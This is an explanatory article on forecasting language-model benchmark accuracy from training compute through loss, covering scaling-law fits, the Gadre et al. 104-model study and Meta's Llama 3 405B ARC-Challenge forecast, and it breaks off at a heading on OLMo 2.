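# Two-stage prediction of benchmark accuracy from training compute through loss

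## How a benchmark score is forecast from compute

Two-stage prediction is a method for forecasting how well a large language model will do on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, before its developer trains it. The developer first trains a series of much smaller models and uses them to fit a formula for how loss, a measure of error, falls as training compute increases. A second formula then converts the large model's predicted loss into a percentage of correct answers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) describes the method and applies it to Llama 3 405B, the largest model in that family. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies a version of it to eight benchmarks and to the openly released OLMo 2 models. Developers want such forecasts because they can usually afford to train a model of the largest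 size only once.

### Loss

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss on a text, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it assigned to the tokens that actually appeared. In the sentence "I really like chocolate", an example from *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026), the last word contributes the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to "chocolate" after "I really like". A token with a probability of one in eight adds 3 bits if the logarithm has base 2, or 2.08 nats if it is the natural logarithm, and a token predicted with certainty adds nothing. The number of bits is the least storage needed to record the token so that someone who has the model can recover it exactly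 (Greene, 2026, *Compression and Intelligence*), so a model that predicts text better can also compress it more.

Loss per token depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Llama 3's tokenizer averages 3.94 characters of English per token, and Llama 2's averages 3.17. If two models predict English equally well, at 0.75 bits per character, the one using Llama 2's tokenizer has a loss of 2.4 bits per token and the one using Llama 3's has a loss of 3.0. Dividing the total loss on a text by its length in bytes instead of tokens removes most of this problem, and the result is called bits per byte. In plain English text, a character is nearly always one byte.

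The choice of text used to measure loss also matters. General loss is the average over ordinary text held out from the training data, such as web pages. Task loss is measured only on the correct answers to a benchmark's questions, and is usually divided by the length of the answer.

In November 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed loss as a common measure for comparing developers in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He also published the losses of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all measured on one held-out dataset from the company's codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Raschka notes that the metric measures token prediction, not success at tasks, and would like to see the same chart plotted against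 training compute instead of dates. Forecasting a benchmark score from compute requires both of the relationships missing from the chart, the one between compute and loss and the one between loss and task success.

### Compute and the first stage

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Write N for how many there are and D for the number of training tokens. Running one token through the model takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and the backward pass, which works out the adjustments, takes about twice as much arithmetic again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

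C ≈ 6ND

Training compute, C, is counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs) and is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. For Llama 3 405B, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, this formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs, which is the figure Meta reports. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) counted the operations more fully for six model sizes in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and found the formula accurate to within about 10%.

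Their paper is also the source of the formula on which many first stages rest:

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

L is the loss, and A, B, α, β and E are constants to fit. The first term is the penalty for limited model size, which shrinks as N grows. The second is the penalty for limited training. E is the loss that would remain if model size and training were both infinite. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret it as the entropy of natural text, the uncertainty that no predictor can remove because the same words can continue in several ways. From more than 400 training runs, they obtained E = 1.69 (in nats per token), A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

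Researchers don't observe E directly. They estimate it along with the formula's other parameters, and the estimate can be strange. When Bhagia and colleagues fitted the same formula to task loss on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, they got an E of 0.00. Taken literally, this means that a large enough model with enough data would predict the exact wording of every correct answer with certainty.

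A simpler version uses compute alone, with its own constants:

L(C) = A/C^α + E

Loss can be predicted from compute when the developer splits compute between model size and training data in a consistent way. The same amount of compute can train a large model on few tokens or a small model on many. If a developer trains models of several sizes with the same compute and plots final loss against size, the points form a U-shaped curve. The model with the lowest loss is compute-optimal.

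Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, was much larger than the model size that minimizes loss for its compute. To demonstrate this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with roughly the same compute, but with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Their formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. It gives 1.96 for a hypothetical model with 7 billion parameters and 14 trillion tokens, which would need the same compute as Chinchilla.

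That last model is overtrained, meaning it is trained on more tokens than would minimise loss for the compute used. Developers do this on purpose because a small model is cheaper to run, and Meta trained the smaller Llama 3 models far past the compute-optimal point for this reason. The usual rule of thumb for that point is about 20 tokens per parameter, and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model had nearly thirty times as many. L(C) predicts the same loss for an overtrained model and a compute-optimal one with the same compute, so Bhagia and colleagues preferred L(N, D) for their forecasts.

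### Accuracy, chance and the format of the test

Accuracy is the share of questions that a model gets right. The accuracy expected from random guessing, called the chance level, is 50% on a test with two options per question, 25% with four and 20% with five.

How a model answers a test question depends on the format. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for such tests, illustrates this with a grade-school science question that asks whether Earth's core is mainly made of basalt, iron, magma or quartz.

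In ranked classification, the prompt contains the question but not the options. The tester appends each option in turn and records the loss on it. Suppose the losses, in bits per byte, are 0.8 for iron, 0.9 for magma, 1.1 for basalt and 1.5 for quartz. Iron has the lowest loss, so it counts as the model's answer, which is correct. The task loss is the loss on the correct answer, here 0.8. If the loss on magma were 0.7 instead, the task loss would still be 0.8, but the model would get the question wrong. Task loss therefore cannot determine accuracy exactly, because accuracy also depends on the losses on the wrong answers. Dividing each loss by the answer's length keeps short answers from having an unfair advantage over long ones. For some benchmarks, Gu and colleagues instead compare each answer's probability with its probability when the question is absent.

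In multiple-choice format, the prompt lists all four options with letters, and the model's answer is the letter to which it assigns the highest probability. The correct answer in this example is B.

In free generation, the model writes a reply and a program checks it, in the simplest case by searching for the correct answer, such as "iron". *Global PIQA* (2025), a commonsense benchmark in more than 100 languages, uses free generation with up to 2,048 tokens of output for models trained to follow instructions, and ranked classification for models trained only to continue text. If the prompt lists no options, the chance level of free generation is close to zero.

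Names for these formats vary. Gu and colleagues call ranked classification the "cloze" formulation, and *Models Know Models Best* (2026), which compares formats across 22 models, calls multiple choice "symbol-based".

The choice of format can change a score substantially. On ARC-Challenge, a set of harder science questions, Gu and colleagues measured Llama 3 70B at 93.7% in multiple-choice format and 69.0% in ranked classification. But the weakest eight of the 15 models in that study scored near chance in multiple-choice format and above chance in ranked classification. The study also followed one 7-billion-parameter model through its training on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. Its multiple-choice score stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens and then overtook the ranked score. Until then, the model had evidently learned some of the knowledge but not how to answer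 with a letter. A forecast therefore applies to only one format, and ranked classification is easier to forecast from small models.

The method predicts loss first partly because loss can show a trend when benchmark scores do not. If every small model scores 25% on a four-option test, the scores contain no trend to extend, but the models' loss may still be falling steadily with each increase in compute.

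### The procedure

In outline, a developer does the following:

1. Train a ladder, which is a set of small models that share one recipe (architecture and data mix) and increase in scale. Record the loss and the accuracy of each.
2. Fit the first stage: find the constants in L(C) or L(N, D) that best reproduce the ladder's losses.
3. Fit the second stage: find a curve that converts loss into accuracy. Its formula is the link function, and the usual choice is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, which runs from chance level up to a ceiling.
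4. Chain the two. Put the target model's planned compute, or its size and data, into the first formula, and put the resulting loss into the second.
5. Train the target model and compare.

The numbers below are invented. The benchmark has four options per question, and every model has about 20 tokens per parameter.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOPs) | Task loss (bits per byte) | Accuracy |
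|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder 1 | 0.29 billion | 5.8 billion | 10^19 | 1.50 | 25% |
| Ladder 2 | 0.91 billion | 18 billion | 10^20 | 1.20 | 26% |
| Ladder 3 | 2.9 billion | 58 billion | 10^21 | 0.99 | 32% |
| Target | 29 billion | 580 billion | 10^23 | forecast 0.74, actual 0.76 | forecast 57%, actual 52% |

If E is 0.50, the losses of the three ladder models exceed E by 1.00, 0.70 and 0.49, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies this removable part of the loss by 0.7 (α ≈ 0.155 in the formula). The target has a hundred times the compute of the third model, so the removable part of its loss is forecast to be 0.49 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.24. Adding E gives a forecast loss of 0.74.

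For the second stage, suppose that this sigmoid fits the three pairs of loss and accuracy:

Acc(L) = 0.25 + 0.75/(1 + e^(8(L − 0.70)))

The 0.25 is chance level, and the 0.75 is the distance from chance to a perfect score. At a loss of 0.70, accuracy is halfway between chance and perfect, and the 8 sets how steep the curve is. A loss of 0.74 gives an accuracy of 57%. That would be hard to guess from the accuracy column alone, where the first tenfold increase in compute added one point and the second added six.

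### Errors, and why a good fit is not a good forecast

The invented target then scores 52%. Absolute error is the gap in percentage points, here 5. Relative error divides the gap by the actual value:

relative error = |forecast − actual| / actual × 100%

That comes to 9.6%. Reports of forecast accuracy use both absolute and relative error, which are easy to confuse and can rank the same forecasts differently. For example, a 5-point miss on a model that scores 90% is a relative error of only 5.6%.

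Both stages contributed to the five-point error. Putting the target's actual loss, 0.76, into the sigmoid gives an accuracy of 54%. So three of the points come from the loss forecast, which was off by 0.02 on a steep part of the curve, and the other two come from the sigmoid.

None of this was visible beforehand, because the first-stage curve passed exactly through all three ladder losses, as expected when a formula with three adjustable constants is fitted to three points. Bhagia and colleagues distinguish fitting error, the distance between the curve and the models used to fit it, from prediction error, the distance between the curve and a target model left out of the fit. In their first stage, the average fitting error was between 0.2% and 1.2%, depending on the benchmark. The prediction error, averaged over the benchmarks, was 5.2% for a target with 7 billion parameters and 6.6% for one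 with 13 billion.

Some of that gap is noise, but the form of the curve can also contribute. Extrapolating a power law assumes that models nobody has trained yet will follow it. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the lowest loss they could reach at each level of compute curved slightly away from a pure power law, and that projections from their smallest models differed from those from their larger ones.

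## Average error from general loss: the 104-model study of 2024

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) published an early full version of this procedure in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*. They use general loss as the middle step and forecast a single number, the average top-1 error over a set of benchmarks. Top-1 error is the share of questions on which the model's first-choice answer is wrong, or 100% minus accuracy. They checked their forecasts against larger models excluded from the fit.

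### The testbed

The team trained 104 models on three public datasets of mostly web text: C4 (138 billion tokens), RefinedWeb (600 billion) and RedPajama (1.15 trillion). For each dataset, they trained models of four sizes (11, 79, 154 and 411 million parameters) at eight ratios of tokens to parameters, from 5 to 640. This gave 95 models rather than 96, because C4 has too little text to train the 411-million-parameter model at the highest ratio without repeats. The other nine are two models with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 6.9 billion for each dataset.

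To find good settings for the small models, the team first trained 435 others and kept four configurations. They checked that a curve through those four also predicted the losses of models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, so they already knew that the ladder extrapolated well at 20 tokens per parameter. They also excluded the models in one band of compute, which did better than the trend, probably because those models had taken more training steps. A developer with a less carefully tuned ladder might see larger errors.

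### A first stage that allows for overtraining

To account for overtraining, which L(C) ignores, Gadre and colleagues added the ratio of tokens to parameters, M = D/N. Since C = 6ND, compute and M together determine the size of the model and of its training data:

N = √(C/(6M)) and D = √(CM/6)

They put these into Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for L(N, D) and assumed that its two exponents, α and β, are equal. The result is

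L(C, M) = E + (a·M^η + b·M^(−η))·C^(−η)

where η is half of α, and a and b are A and B with the factors of 6 absorbed. The first term in the brackets grows with M, because at fixed compute a higher ratio means a smaller model. The second shrinks, because the model sees more data. Equality is only an approximation, but a version without it leads to the same main conclusion: overtraining changes the factor in front of the power law and leaves its exponent alone.

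On a log-log plot of L − E against compute, models with the same M should therefore lie on a straight line, and the lines for different values of M should be parallel. The team saw this pattern in their small models for ratios from 20 to 640. Forecasting then requires few training runs, because a few models at one ratio can fix the slope and a single overtrained model can fix the effect of M. Their default first stage fits the formula's four constants to only five models. Four have 20 tokens per parameter, and the fifth is the 11-million-parameter model at 320.

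For models trained on RedPajama, with loss in nats per token on held-out C4 text, the fit was

L(C, M) = 1.84 + (212·M^0.136 + 367·M^(−0.136))·C^(−0.136)

The two main targets were an overtrained model with 1.4 billion parameters and 900 billion training tokens (640 tokens per parameter) and a model with 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion tokens (20 tokens per parameter). The loss forecast had a relative error of 0.7% for each. The five ladder models used 2.4 × 10^19 FLOPs in total, which the paper reports as a 300-fold reduction in compute. The formula C = 6ND gives a factor of about 315 for the overtrained target and about 240 for the larger one.

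The overtrained target used about a third more compute than the 6.9-billion-parameter model, but the formula gives it a higher loss, about 2.54 compared with 2.46. A law based on compute alone would give it the lower loss.

The first stage was less reliable in other settings. For the same 1.4-billion-parameter run, the forecast of loss on held-out RedPajama text was off by 15.4%. The model did better than predicted, and the team suspected that its very long training run had included near-duplicates of the test text. For models trained on C4, which is filtered to keep English, the forecasts had large errors on programming languages but not on German. Models trained on 5 tokens per parameter did not follow the trend. The fitted constants also imply that the best ratio for RedPajama is about 7, but the models closest to the lowest achievable loss had ratios between 10 and 80. The team attributes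 this mismatch to fitting the law only to models with ratios of 20 or more.

### The link from loss to average error

When the team plotted average error against C4 loss, error fell faster and faster as loss went down. They proposed this link function:

Err(L) = ε − k·exp(−γL)

The constants ε, k and γ come from the fit. For RedPajama, they were 0.857, 2.21 and 0.715.

If loss is very high, the exponential term vanishes and the error is ε, which should be close to the error from guessing. The 17 benchmarks in the main average have a mean chance level of 19%, so guessing would give an error of 81%, a little below the fitted ε of 85.7%. The constant k sets how far error drops below ε at a given loss, and γ sets how quickly that drop grows as loss falls.

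The formula is also a power law in perplexity, another common measure of prediction quality. Perplexity is e^L when loss is in nats. A perplexity of 12 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. Since exp(−γL) = (e^L)^(−γ),

Err = ε − k·PP^(−γ)

With γ = 0.715, halving the perplexity multiplies the distance below ε by 2^0.715, or about 1.64.

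This form follows from probability in a simple case. Suppose a model must produce an answer of ℓ tokens exactly and gives each correct token a probability of 1/PP. The whole answer is then right with probability PP^(−ℓ), and the error is 1 − PP^(−ℓ). This is the team's formula with ε = 1, k = 1 and γ = ℓ, and Schaeffer and colleagues had used it in 2023 to explain why accuracy can seem to jump. The fitted constants can't be read this literally, because a γ of 0.715 would mean an answer shorter than one token, and the team measured perplexity on web pages rather than on answers.

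Unlike a sigmoid, the curve levels off only at the high-loss end. It would give an error of −135% at a loss of zero, but the first stage prevents this because loss cannot fall below E. At the RedPajama value of E, 1.84, the formula gives an error of 26%. An infinitely large model trained on infinite data would have this error if both fits held that far. No model in the testbed has a loss close enough to 1.84 to test this.

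The relationship between loss and average error also depends on the training data. At a C4 loss of 2.5, the fitted curves give an average error of 54% for models trained on C4 and 49% for models trained on either of the other datasets. Training on C4 lowers loss on C4 text without a matching gain on the benchmarks. A developer who changes the data mix must therefore refit the second stage, which is one reason later studies tried task loss instead.

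### The forecasts, and why the second stage needed a larger model

The second stage used the five ladder models and a sixth model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Training all six took 2.7 × 10^20 FLOPs, or roughly 1,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. The sixth model accounts for about 90% of that compute. The five smaller models took about 100 hours, compared with 17,000 hours for the 6.9-billion-parameter target.

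Gadre and colleagues predicted the average error of the 6.9-billion-parameter model to within a relative 0.05%, and the average error of the overtrained 1.4-billion-parameter model to within 3.6%. Both models used more than 20 times the training compute of the models in the fit. Since the average errors were near 50%, the predictions were off by a few hundredths of a percentage point for the larger model and a little under two points for the smaller one.

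The 0.05% error for RedPajama is probably partly luck. The same procedure gave relative errors of 0.14% for the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on C4 and 2.94% for the one trained on RefinedWeb, and nothing suggests that RedPajama is fundamentally easier to forecast. An error of about 3% better describes the method's accuracy on this average. That is still useful, because on the fitted curve, assuming that the 6.9-billion-parameter model would do no better than the 1.4-billion-parameter one in the fit would have given an error of about 17%.

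The table gives approximate values from the two RedPajama formulas.

| Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Use | C4 loss | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.011 billion | 20 | both fits | 5.4 | 81% |
| 0.011 billion | 320 | both fits | 4.6 | 77% |
| 0.079 billion | 20 | both fits | 3.9 | 72% |
| 0.154 billion | 20 | both fits | 3.6 | 69% |
| 0.411 billion | 20 | both fits | 3.2 | 63% |
| 1.4 billion | 20 | second fit only | 2.8 | 56% |
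| 1.4 billion | 640 | target | 2.5 | 50% |
| 6.9 billion | 20 | target | 2.5 | 48% |

The smallest model performs at the level of guessing, so it helps to locate ε but provides almost no information about how fast error falls later. Its loss is still useful for the first stage. The forecast depends on the steep part of the error curve, which only the larger models reach. Without the sixth model, the forecast for the 6.9-billion-parameter target has to extend the curve from 63% down to 48%, and including that model cuts the gap by about half.

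When the team removed that model, the relative error for RedPajama rose from 0.05% to 10.64%, the latter equal to about five percentage points of accuracy. For RefinedWeb it rose from 2.94% to 15.79%, and for C4 only from 0.14% to 0.42%. A second stage that takes little compute can therefore work, but a developer could not know beforehand whether it would.

### How the team chose the 17 tasks

The team ran every model on 46 tasks from LLM-Foundry, an evaluation suite by the company MosaicML. Their main average covers 17 of these, chosen to measure signal instead of noise. A task qualified if at least one model with 154 million parameters, at any ratio and on any dataset, scored at least 10 percentage points above chance. MMLU and ARC-Challenge did not qualify. HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most likely continuation of a short description, is in the average twice, once with no worked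 examples in the prompt and once with ten.

This rule doesn't use the target models' scores, so the team didn't pick tasks for the accuracy of their forecasts. But it favors tasks on which tiny models already make progress. Eight of the 17 tasks have a chance level of zero, so a score of 10% is enough for them to qualify. A forecast of this average therefore doesn't show that the method can predict when a model will start to do well on a task that every small model fails.

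The average is predictable even without the task selection. Over all 46 tasks, the relative errors for the 6.9-billion-parameter models were 0.76%, 2.10% and 2.76% for C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. The team also varied the 10-point threshold. Error stayed below 10% until the threshold reached about 35 points above chance, and it rose sharply at 40, when very few tasks were left. They could drop 40 of the 46 tasks and still get a fairly stable result.

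The good result on all 46 tasks is less impressive than it looks, however, because a task on which every model guesses adds a constant to the average, which is easy to forecast. In the 2024 version of the paper, for example, the relative errors for MMLU were between 0.12% and 2.82%, lower than for any other single task it listed. The models scored close to chance on MMLU, so a forecast of no progress would have been about as accurate.

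### What averaging hides

Single tasks with real movement fared much worse. These are the relative errors for the 6.9-billion-parameter models, where LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage and OpenBookQA, which is not one of the 17, tests elementary science:

| Task | Trained on C4 | Trained on RedPajama | Trained on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 79.6% | 25.7% | 82.0% |
| ARC-Easy | 29.0% | 5.2% | 26.1% |
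| OpenBookQA | 16.8% | 8.4% | 1.9% |
| LAMBADA | 15.0% | 14.4% | 16.6% |
| Average of 17 | 0.1% | below 0.1% | 2.9% |

Using more compute for the fit didn't reliably make the forecasts more accurate. Removing the 1.4-billion-parameter model cut the HellaSwag error for RefinedWeb from 82% to 6.5% and the ARC-Easy error for C4 from 29% to 0.9%, but raised the OpenBookQA error for C4 from 17% to 96%. Such large changes from removing one data point show that the six points don't reliably determine the three constants, so it is hard to tell whether the accurate forecasts were lucky.

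Averaging helps partly because random errors cancel. If each task's score had independent noise of 2 points, the noise in the average of 17 would be 2/√17, or about half a point, which would make the fitted constants steadier. Averaging also combines curves with different shapes. In Gadre and colleagues' plots, ARC-Easy follows the exponential curve, a BIG-bench task on computer-science algorithms changes in a sudden step, and MathQA stays around chance. Several steps at different losses add up to a nearly smooth slope, so a simple formula can fit the average even if it fits few of the individual tasks.

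Averaging does not remove errors that all the tasks share. If the loss forecast is too low, the error forecasts for most tasks will also be too low. The accuracy of the first stage therefore matters more for an average than for a single noisy benchmark, where other errors would be much larger than the error from the loss forecast.

Average error may be enough for a developer to choose between training recipes. The team ranked the nine largest models by predicted error and by actual error, and the rank correlation was 0.88 for the 17 tasks and 0.93 for all 46, where 1 is a perfect match. But the team had used three of these models to fit the second stage, and the nine differ in size and training length as well as data, so this test was easier than ranking close competitors.

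The team left accurate forecasts of individual tasks to future work. A later meta-analysis, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025), found a close fit to linear scaling in only 39% of cases.

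## Llama 3 405B: forecasting ARC-Challenge before training

Meta used one set of small training runs both to choose the size of Llama 3 405B, its largest model, and to predict that model's score on ARC-Challenge. Gadre and colleagues had predicted an average over 17 tasks, which excluded ARC-Challenge because it was too hard for the small models in their study. Llama 3 405B had about 5,000 times the training compute of the largest model whose performance they predicted.

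### Choosing the size with IsoFLOP curves

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes training runs at ten levels of compute between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOPs, with models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters. Meta trained several model sizes at each level. Plotting the general loss of the models at one level against their training tokens gives a U-shaped curve like the one in the first section, called an IsoFLOP curve (iso means equal).

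To find the bottom of each U, the team fitted a parabola to the losses, with tokens on a logarithmic scale, and treated its lowest point as the compute-optimal model for that level. They then fitted a power law to these low points:

D*(C) = 0.299 · C^0.537

D* is the best number of training tokens for compute C, and C/(6D*) is the matching number of parameters. These are approximate values from the formula:

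| Compute (FLOPs) | Best number of tokens | Parameters | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^18 | 3.6 billion | 0.28 billion | 13 |
| 10^20 | 16 billion | 1.0 billion | 16 |
| 10^22 | 195 billion | 8.6 billion | 23 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 16.3 trillion | 389 billion | 42 |

Meta's own extrapolation to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs, presumably with unrounded constants, gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. Because the exponent is above 0.5, the optimal number of tokens grows faster with compute than the optimal number of parameters, and the ratio of tokens to parameters is about twice the usual rule of thumb of 20.

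Extrapolating this far makes the predicted number of tokens very sensitive to the exponent. The text of Meta's paper gives the constants as 0.53 and 0.29, with which the formula gives only 10.5 trillion tokens. But the team noticed that the IsoFLOP curves became flatter around their minimum as compute increased, so a moderate error in model size should raise the loss only slightly. They chose a model with 405 billion parameters and trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens.

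Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, extracted the data points from Meta's published graph and refitted them. A parabola only approximates a real IsoFLOP curve. If loss responds differently to model size and to data, the curve is lopsided and the parabola's lowest point is slightly off. The error can also grow with compute if the sizes tested are not centered on the true optimum. Compared with a direct fit of L(N, D), the parabola method overestimated the optimal number of tokens by about 60%. They estimated the waste at 6.5% of the training compute, or $1.4 million (90% interval: $0.4 million to $2.9 million). When they filtered out the off-center and weakly curved data, the two methods nearly agreed.

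This criticism applies to the choice of model size and hardly affects the accuracy forecast, which starts from compute and assumes that the target model is compute-optimal. A model that wastes 6.5% of its compute performs like an optimal model trained with 6.5% less compute, a difference of only 0.03 orders of magnitude.

### From compute to accuracy

For the accuracy forecast, Meta switched from general loss to task loss on ARC-Challenge, measured per character. The first stage is a straight line fitted to the compute-optimal small models. Meta gives no formula, but its graph has a logarithmic compute axis and an ordinary loss axis, so the line is presumably

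L = a − b · log C

Each tenfold increase in compute then lowers task loss by the same amount. Unlike the power laws in the previous sections, this formula has no floor E, so it must fail at large enough compute, but it may still be a good approximation over a limited range.

The lowest point of a parabola usually falls between two models that the team trained, and the paper doesn't explain how they obtained the task loss there.

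The second stage is a sigmoid from task loss to accuracy, which Meta fitted to both the small models and its older Llama 2 models. To make the forecast, Meta put 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs into the first-stage line and the resulting task loss into the sigmoid. Meta also used a similar method to compare data mixes. It trained several small models on each candidate mix, predicted how a large model would perform on that mix, and then trained a larger model on the chosen mix as a check.

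### Why a sigmoid is plausible

Meta doesn't explain why it chose a sigmoid. Bhagia and colleagues, who adopted it from Meta, point out that accuracy is near chance for weak models, which have high task loss, and approaches 100% for strong models as task loss gets low. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), a study of model capability per parameter, gives much the same reason. This explains the two ends of the curve but not its shape between them.

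A fuller explanation, not given in Meta's paper, starts with each question's margin, which is the lowest loss among the wrong options minus the loss on the right option. In the earlier example about Earth's core, the loss was 0.8 on iron and 0.9 on magma, so the margin was 0.1. In ranked classification, the model is right when the margin is positive, so its accuracy is the share of questions with a positive margin.

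Now suppose that one model's margins have a logistic distribution with center μ and scale s. This is a bell curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal distribution. The share of margins above zero is

Acc = 1/(1 + e^(−μ/s))

Suppose also that the center rises in a straight line as task loss falls, so that μ = c(L₀ − L), where L₀ is the task loss at which half the margins are positive. Substituting this gives

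Acc(L) = 1/(1 + e^(k(L − L₀))), with k = c/s

This is a sigmoid whose steepness k depends on how similar the questions are. If the margins are close together, s is small, and most questions change from wrong to right over a narrow range of loss. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models and benchmarks on one scale of capability and difficulty, interprets the slope of its sigmoid the same way. In the first section's invented example, where k was 8, if margins grow as fast as task loss falls (c = 1), then s is 0.125 and the standard deviation of the margins is about 0.23 bits per byte.

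At high loss this formula falls to zero instead of chance level. The usual repair is to add a floor g, the chance level:

Acc(L) = g + (1 − g)/(1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

This amounts to assuming that the model guesses on the questions it would otherwise get wrong. That assumption doesn't follow from the margin argument, in which a negative margin means a wrong answer.

Apart from the floor, the derivation needs four assumptions:

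- The margins have a logistic distribution.
- Their spread stays the same as models improve.
- The center of the distribution is linear in task loss.
- The constants are the same for the small models, the older models and the target.

A good fit is weak evidence for the first assumption. If the margins were normally distributed, the link would be a probit curve, and a well-matched logistic curve never differs from that by more than about a percentage point. *EdgeBench* (2026), a study of how AI agents' scores rise with time spent in an environment, found that several S-shaped curves fitted its data almost equally well and concluded that fit alone couldn't show which was correct. The difference matters more near 100% accuracy. At the point where the probit curve gives an error rate of 0.1%, the matched logistic curve gives about 0.5%.

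Question difficulties in real benchmarks may also be more clustered than a smooth distribution allows. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) estimated the difficulty of every question in 25 benchmarks. In ten of them, the questions would have to move by an average of at least 10% of the difficulty range to be evenly spread. A logistic distribution is uneven too, so this doesn't refute the assumption. But accuracy should rise quickly where questions cluster and stall where there are gaps, and a sigmoid can't reproduce those steps.

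The third and fourth assumptions are more doubtful, because they require the losses on wrong answers to rise and fall with the loss on right ones. For example, a model that gives the right option a probability of 0.4 answers correctly if the other 0.6 is spread evenly over three wrong options, but incorrectly if one wrong option gets all of it. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) tested this with five model families. On ARC-Challenge, the log-likelihood of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of questions. Rescaling the probabilities so that the listed options summed to one reduced that share to 40%, and the correlations fell further for accuracy.

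Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these fluctuations don't cancel out when you average over questions. That is a good reason to distrust a link function that nobody has checked on the benchmark being predicted. But a whole benchmark could still have a smooth link, because the derivation depends only on the overall distribution of margins, which can shift steadily even while individual margins fluctuate.

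### What the older models contribute

The largest Llama 2 model used about a fiftieth of the flagship's compute and roughly 80 times that of the largest new small model. Including the Llama 2 family therefore gives the sigmoid fit data much closer to the target without any extra training. *Densing Law of LLMs* does the same with existing open models, because most of its own small models perform no better than chance. The 2026 Delphi forecast also relies on external models.

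The older models may follow a different curve, because Meta trained Llama 2 with a different tokenizer on 1.8 trillion tokens of a different data mix. Measuring loss per character puts both families in the same units, but two models with equal task loss may still differ in accuracy.

There is some evidence that they would be close. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024), which compares models trained on different datasets, found that loss on a benchmark and classification error were related by a common trend across those datasets. Combining the two families using general loss would be riskier, because the link Gadre and colleagues found shifted when the training data changed.

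Meta doesn't show what the forecast would have been without Llama 2. Two of Gadre and colleagues' three forecasts became much worse without the largest model in the second stage, so the Llama 2 models may well have been essential. In that case, a developer without earlier models would need another developer's models to copy the procedure.

### How much the result shows

Meta calls the forecast "quite accurate" and reports that it "only slightly underestimates" the 405B model's final performance. Meta gives no number for the forecast or the error.

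The first stage is the more impressive of the two because it extrapolated much further. Llama 3 405B used 3,800 times the compute of the largest run used to fit the line. That is about three and a half orders of magnitude, a little less than the "over four" in Meta's description, but far more than the factor of about 20 in Gadre and colleagues' tests. For the second stage, the target had only about 50 times the compute of the largest Llama 2 model.

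The accuracy of the final forecast is less informative than it looks if the target score was near the ceiling. Elsewhere in the paper, a table gives the pretrained 405B model's ARC-Challenge score as 96.1%, with a 95% interval of ±1.1 points. Meta doesn't state whether the forecast used the same test setup. The table probably used the multiple-choice format, because its 92.9% for Llama 3 70B is close to Gu and colleagues' score for that model in that format and far above their score in ranked classification. If the forecast was also for a score around 96%, it fell where the sigmoid is only about a fifth as steep as at its midpoint. A sizable error in predicted task loss would then have changed the forecast very little, and a one-point miss would be within sampling error.

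The direction of the miss is also interesting. If task loss levels off toward a floor, a straight line should predict too low a loss and therefore too high a score. Meta's forecast was too low. Several differences between the small runs and the flagship could have pushed the result the other way:

- In the small runs, the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, fell to a tenth of its peak. For the flagship it fell to a hundredth and then to zero, which tends to lower the final loss.
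- Meta changed the flagship's data mix during training, adding mathematical text and removing text that it had found to be of lower quality.
- It favored very high-quality data at the end of training and averaged several checkpoints to produce the final model.
- The flagship saw far more text, so it had more chances to encounter test questions. Meta's contamination analysis doesn't list ARC-Challenge, but on HellaSwag it estimated a gain of 14.3 points for the 405B model.

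Meta didn't measure how any of these factors affected the forecast. These factors could also have hidden a larger error in the fitted curves by partly offsetting it.

The biggest limitation is that Meta shows the forecast for only one benchmark, which it selected, and one success can't establish how often the method works. Meta published the forecast together with the result, after training, and doesn't report whether it tried other benchmarks. A University of Toronto lecturer who taught the method warned students that it works on ARC-Challenge but that other benchmarks are less predictable.

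Readers can check more of the forecasting evidence for some later open model families. Bhagia and colleagues published forecasts and errors on eight benchmarks for OLMo 2, and the Delphi forecast covers GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which small models score close to zero.

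## OLMo 2: eight benchmark forecasts from sixteen small models

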